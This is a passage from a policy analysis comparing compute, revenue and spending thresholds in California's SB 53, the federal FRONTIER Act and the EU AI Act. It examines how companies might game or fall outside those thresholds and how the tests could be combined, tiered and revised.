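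*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, advises against generic tests of a company's size. It cites DeepSeek as a small company with a hugely influential model, and warns that such tests can also cover large companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. *More on SB 53* similarly criticises the law for counting all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. Because all its revenue counts, the invented retail group would have the heavier duties in California, while the FRONTIER Act's test of AI spending would exempt it.

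DeepSeek is a weaker example against SB 53 itself, because the law would not have covered its V3 model whatever the company's revenue. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of California's compute threshold. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

### Affiliates, timing and the classing of costs

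A company might try to escape a revenue test by training models in one subsidiary and selling them through another. The affiliate rules prevent this where the same owner controls both, but neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "control" in its definitions section. A developer could also license its model to an independent company that earns $2 billion a year from it and pays the developer $400 million. The developer would then be below California's revenue threshold. Companies make such deals for ordinary commercial reasons, so a regulator would struggle to show that the threshold was the motive.

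The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate may also contain a drafting error. SB 53 covers companies linked "directly or indirectly", but the federal text mentions only links through an intermediary. A literal reading would therefore leave out a parent company that owns its subsidiary directly. A court might well read the definition more broadly, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a word.

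Two companies might also divide the training. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unaffiliated partner trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total exceeds 10^26, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train a model, and neither partner used that much. The law does add later fine-tuning to the original run, but it doesn't make clear whether this applies when another company did the original run. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so the partners' operations would be counted together.

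The FRONTIER Act would help regulators trace such arrangements, because a privately held large developer has to file a statement naming everyone who owns 5% or more of it. But only developers that accept they are large have to file one.

A revenue threshold can take effect months after a fast-growing developer passes it, even without any manipulation. If a developer's revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, SB 53 treats it as a smaller developer until January 2028. A company close to $500 million in December could remain a smaller developer for another year by starting a large contract in January instead. The FRONTIER Act uses a rolling total, so delaying the contract by a month would gain the company only about a month.

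The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate federal bill, would require some companies to be able to shut their models down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz objects that the bill tests each model's past revenue, so every new model starts outside the rule, even though, as he writes, "Day one is the most dangerous day." He suggests using expected revenue or the whole company's revenue instead. A test of company revenue would immediately cover a new model from an established company, but it would still miss a new company's first model.

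Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act includes gross revenue in its definitions. If customers pay $700 million through a cloud company that keeps 30%, the developer might record $700 million or $490 million as revenue. Accounting standards govern this choice and auditors check it, so a developer has less freedom in making it than in describing a batch of text as a failed experiment.

Spending is easier to reclassify. The FRONTIER Act closes one loophole by counting money whether a company books it as an immediate expense or as an asset whose cost is spread over several years. But it counts only spending "attributable" to AI development. Suppose a developer pays $1.6 billion for chips that it uses both to train models and to answer customers' questions. If it attributes 65% of the cost to development, it has spent $1.04 billion and meets the spending test for a large developer. At 60%, it has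 spent $960 million and does not. If someone asks for records of how the chips were used, those records could settle the question.

The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer spending just under $1 billion could stay below the threshold by testing its models less. Casper and colleagues would exclude work that only reduces risks to society from the count, but developers might then describe other work as safety research. Testing is probably too small a part of a billion-dollar budget for either problem to matter much.

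Holding down actual revenue would be expensive. A company that turns away $50 million in sales to avoid publishing a framework has probably lost more than it saved. French firms reported 49 employees by leaving people off a form, but a developer can't hide sales as easily because its customers have their own invoices. Delay and corporate structure are likelier problems at a revenue threshold, and they matter mainly for developers that are still growing.

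### Joining tests with "or" and with "and"

A law with two tests can impose its duties on developers that meet either one, or only on those that meet both. Suppose a developer is above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and the duties would cost it $10 million. Getting below the compute threshold would cost $3 million in lost performance, and getting below the revenue threshold would cost $40 million in lost profit. The developer would save money by getting below the compute threshold if the law covers only those that meet both tests, but not if it covers those that meet either, because it would then have to get below both thresholds.

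If the duties apply only when a developer meets both tests, this one will cut its compute and save $7 million. If meeting either test is enough, it has to get below both, which costs $43 million, so it accepts the duties. With a and b as the costs of getting below each threshold,

both tests required: cost of escape = the smaller of a and b

either test sufficient: cost of escape = a + b

The sum assumes that getting below one threshold doesn't help with the other. Adding a test that is hard to game therefore does nothing to deter gaming if a developer can still avoid the rule by gaming an easier one.

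Whether a law requires both tests or either one also affects how often it misclassifies models when no one is gaming it. Suppose each test misses 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, and that the errors are independent. A law that requires both tests misses 36% of the dangerous models and flags 1% of the harmless ones, while a law that requires either misses 4% and flags 19%. In reality, compute and revenue tend to rise together, which would bring the two laws' error rates closer, but legislators would still have to choose between missing more dangerous models and flagging more harmless ones.

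SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both its compute and revenue tests, and its lighter duties to any that meet the compute test. A developer that gets its revenue below $500 million escapes only the heavier duties, but one that has kept every model below 10^26 operations escapes all of them, whatever its revenue. The compute test is therefore the weaker point, especially since a developer can plan its compute precisely and a small cut barely affects the model. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act require compute, revenue and spending together, so a developer can escape them by failing any one of the three tests.

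Casper and colleagues propose separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which would be enough on its own. Developers can trade one for the other, because machine-generated data take a lot of computing but cost much less than data from human writers, which take none. Suppose the thresholds are 10^26 operations and $100 million. At $7 million per 10^25 operations, a project that uses 1.2 × 10^26 costs $84 million. Its developer could replace machine-generated text that took 3 × 10^25 operations with human writing for $60 million. The project would then use 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the compute threshold, but its cost would rise to $123 million, which is above the cost threshold.

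A law that applies when a project meets either test covers both versions of this project, while a law that requires both tests covers neither. Casper and colleagues add that each test can compensate for errors or fraud in the other. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much computing they took, but its invoice shows what they cost. The drawbacks are that every developer near a threshold must track both computing and spending, and that an expensive but harmless project may face the full duties.

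Federal and state laws can also combine in this way. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden closely related state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Under the November outline, stronger state laws would survive. A developer operating in California would then have to stay below both the state and federal tests to avoid the heavier duties altogether. This would make those duties harder to avoid, but it would also mean giving up the single national rule that much of the industry wants.

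### Power to designate a model

The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. This power works like another test joined with "or", except that it depends on judgement. Besides size, data and test results, the criteria in Annex XIII include the cost, duration and energy use of training, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

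Designating models based on a list of criteria reduces legal certainty. A developer can calculate its compute before training, but it can't know how the Commission will weigh the criteria afterwards. Some duties are also hard to fulfil late. As Bommasani and colleagues note, a developer can hardly apply special safeguards to its training data if it learns only after release that it needed them. For each designation, the Commission has to gather evidence about a model that the developer had no duty to report, and then defend its decision.

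Discretion is also politically difficult. According to the committee analysis of SB 53, legislators removed the state attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered and replaced it with annual recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. Mowshowitz reports that the first analysis he saw of the FRONTIER Act condemned it because a regulator could move the thresholds. However, the July text allows the regulator only to raise them, which releases developers from duties.

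The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary one broad discretionary power: to restrict or suspend work on any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever its developer's revenue. Final orders would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary would have to justify the restriction at a hearing. Similar limits on a designation power would give developers some protection against arbitrary decisions. However, the Secretary could not restrict a model below 10^26 operations, so the power would not apply to a developer that had stayed just under the compute threshold.

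### Duties that rise in steps

The FRONTIER Act spreads its duties across three tiers, so each threshold adds a smaller burden and developers have less reason to game it. Suppose every extra $10 million of revenue brings a developer $3 million in profit. If duties costing $12 million a year all begin at one threshold, the developer's revenue has to grow $40 million past it before the developer is better off than it was just below. If the duties come in three widely separated steps of $4 million, revenue has to grow only about $13 million past each.

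Steps reduce what each developer can gain by holding back, but not the number of developers with some reason to do so, because three such ranges are as wide in total as the single one. If reorganising a company to fall below a threshold cost $5 million, it would be worth doing to avoid the single jump, but not to avoid any of the steps.

This works only if no step is much larger than the others. The FRONTIER Act's highest tier adds continuing assessment by an outside organisation with access to unredacted records, and developers may dislike this more than all the other duties combined. Each tier also gives companies and regulators another classification to check. Under this bill, they would have to recalculate revenue and spending every month for every affiliate.

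### Moving the threshold as the technology changes

Casper and colleagues recommend revising thresholds and counting rules regularly, for instance every three or six months. The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The longer interval between reviews gives developers time to plan a training run, but they often replace their models several times in two years.

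Whether a compute threshold has to rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold used that way has to rise as more developers reach it, but one meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training methods improve. If the compute needed to produce that ability halves every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2026 would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^25 by 2028.

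The FRONTIER Act mixes the two purposes. It requires the responsible official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to account for efficiency improvements. But the official can only raise the thresholds. If a much smaller model became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

Bommasani and colleagues also want regulators to be able to replace the indicator itself. Like Heim and Koessler, they see compute as an initial filter at most, and they find thresholds based on risk evaluations or on a model's actual impact promising but not yet practical. They would first match the test to the rule's purpose, using revenue for a rule that protects startups, for example, and the model's capabilities for a rule against misuse. They would then ask how early a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure, and whether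 outsiders can check it. On the last point, they cite an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered. Many concluded that they were not, and compliance was low.

SB 53 applies much of this advice to its own revision. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result.
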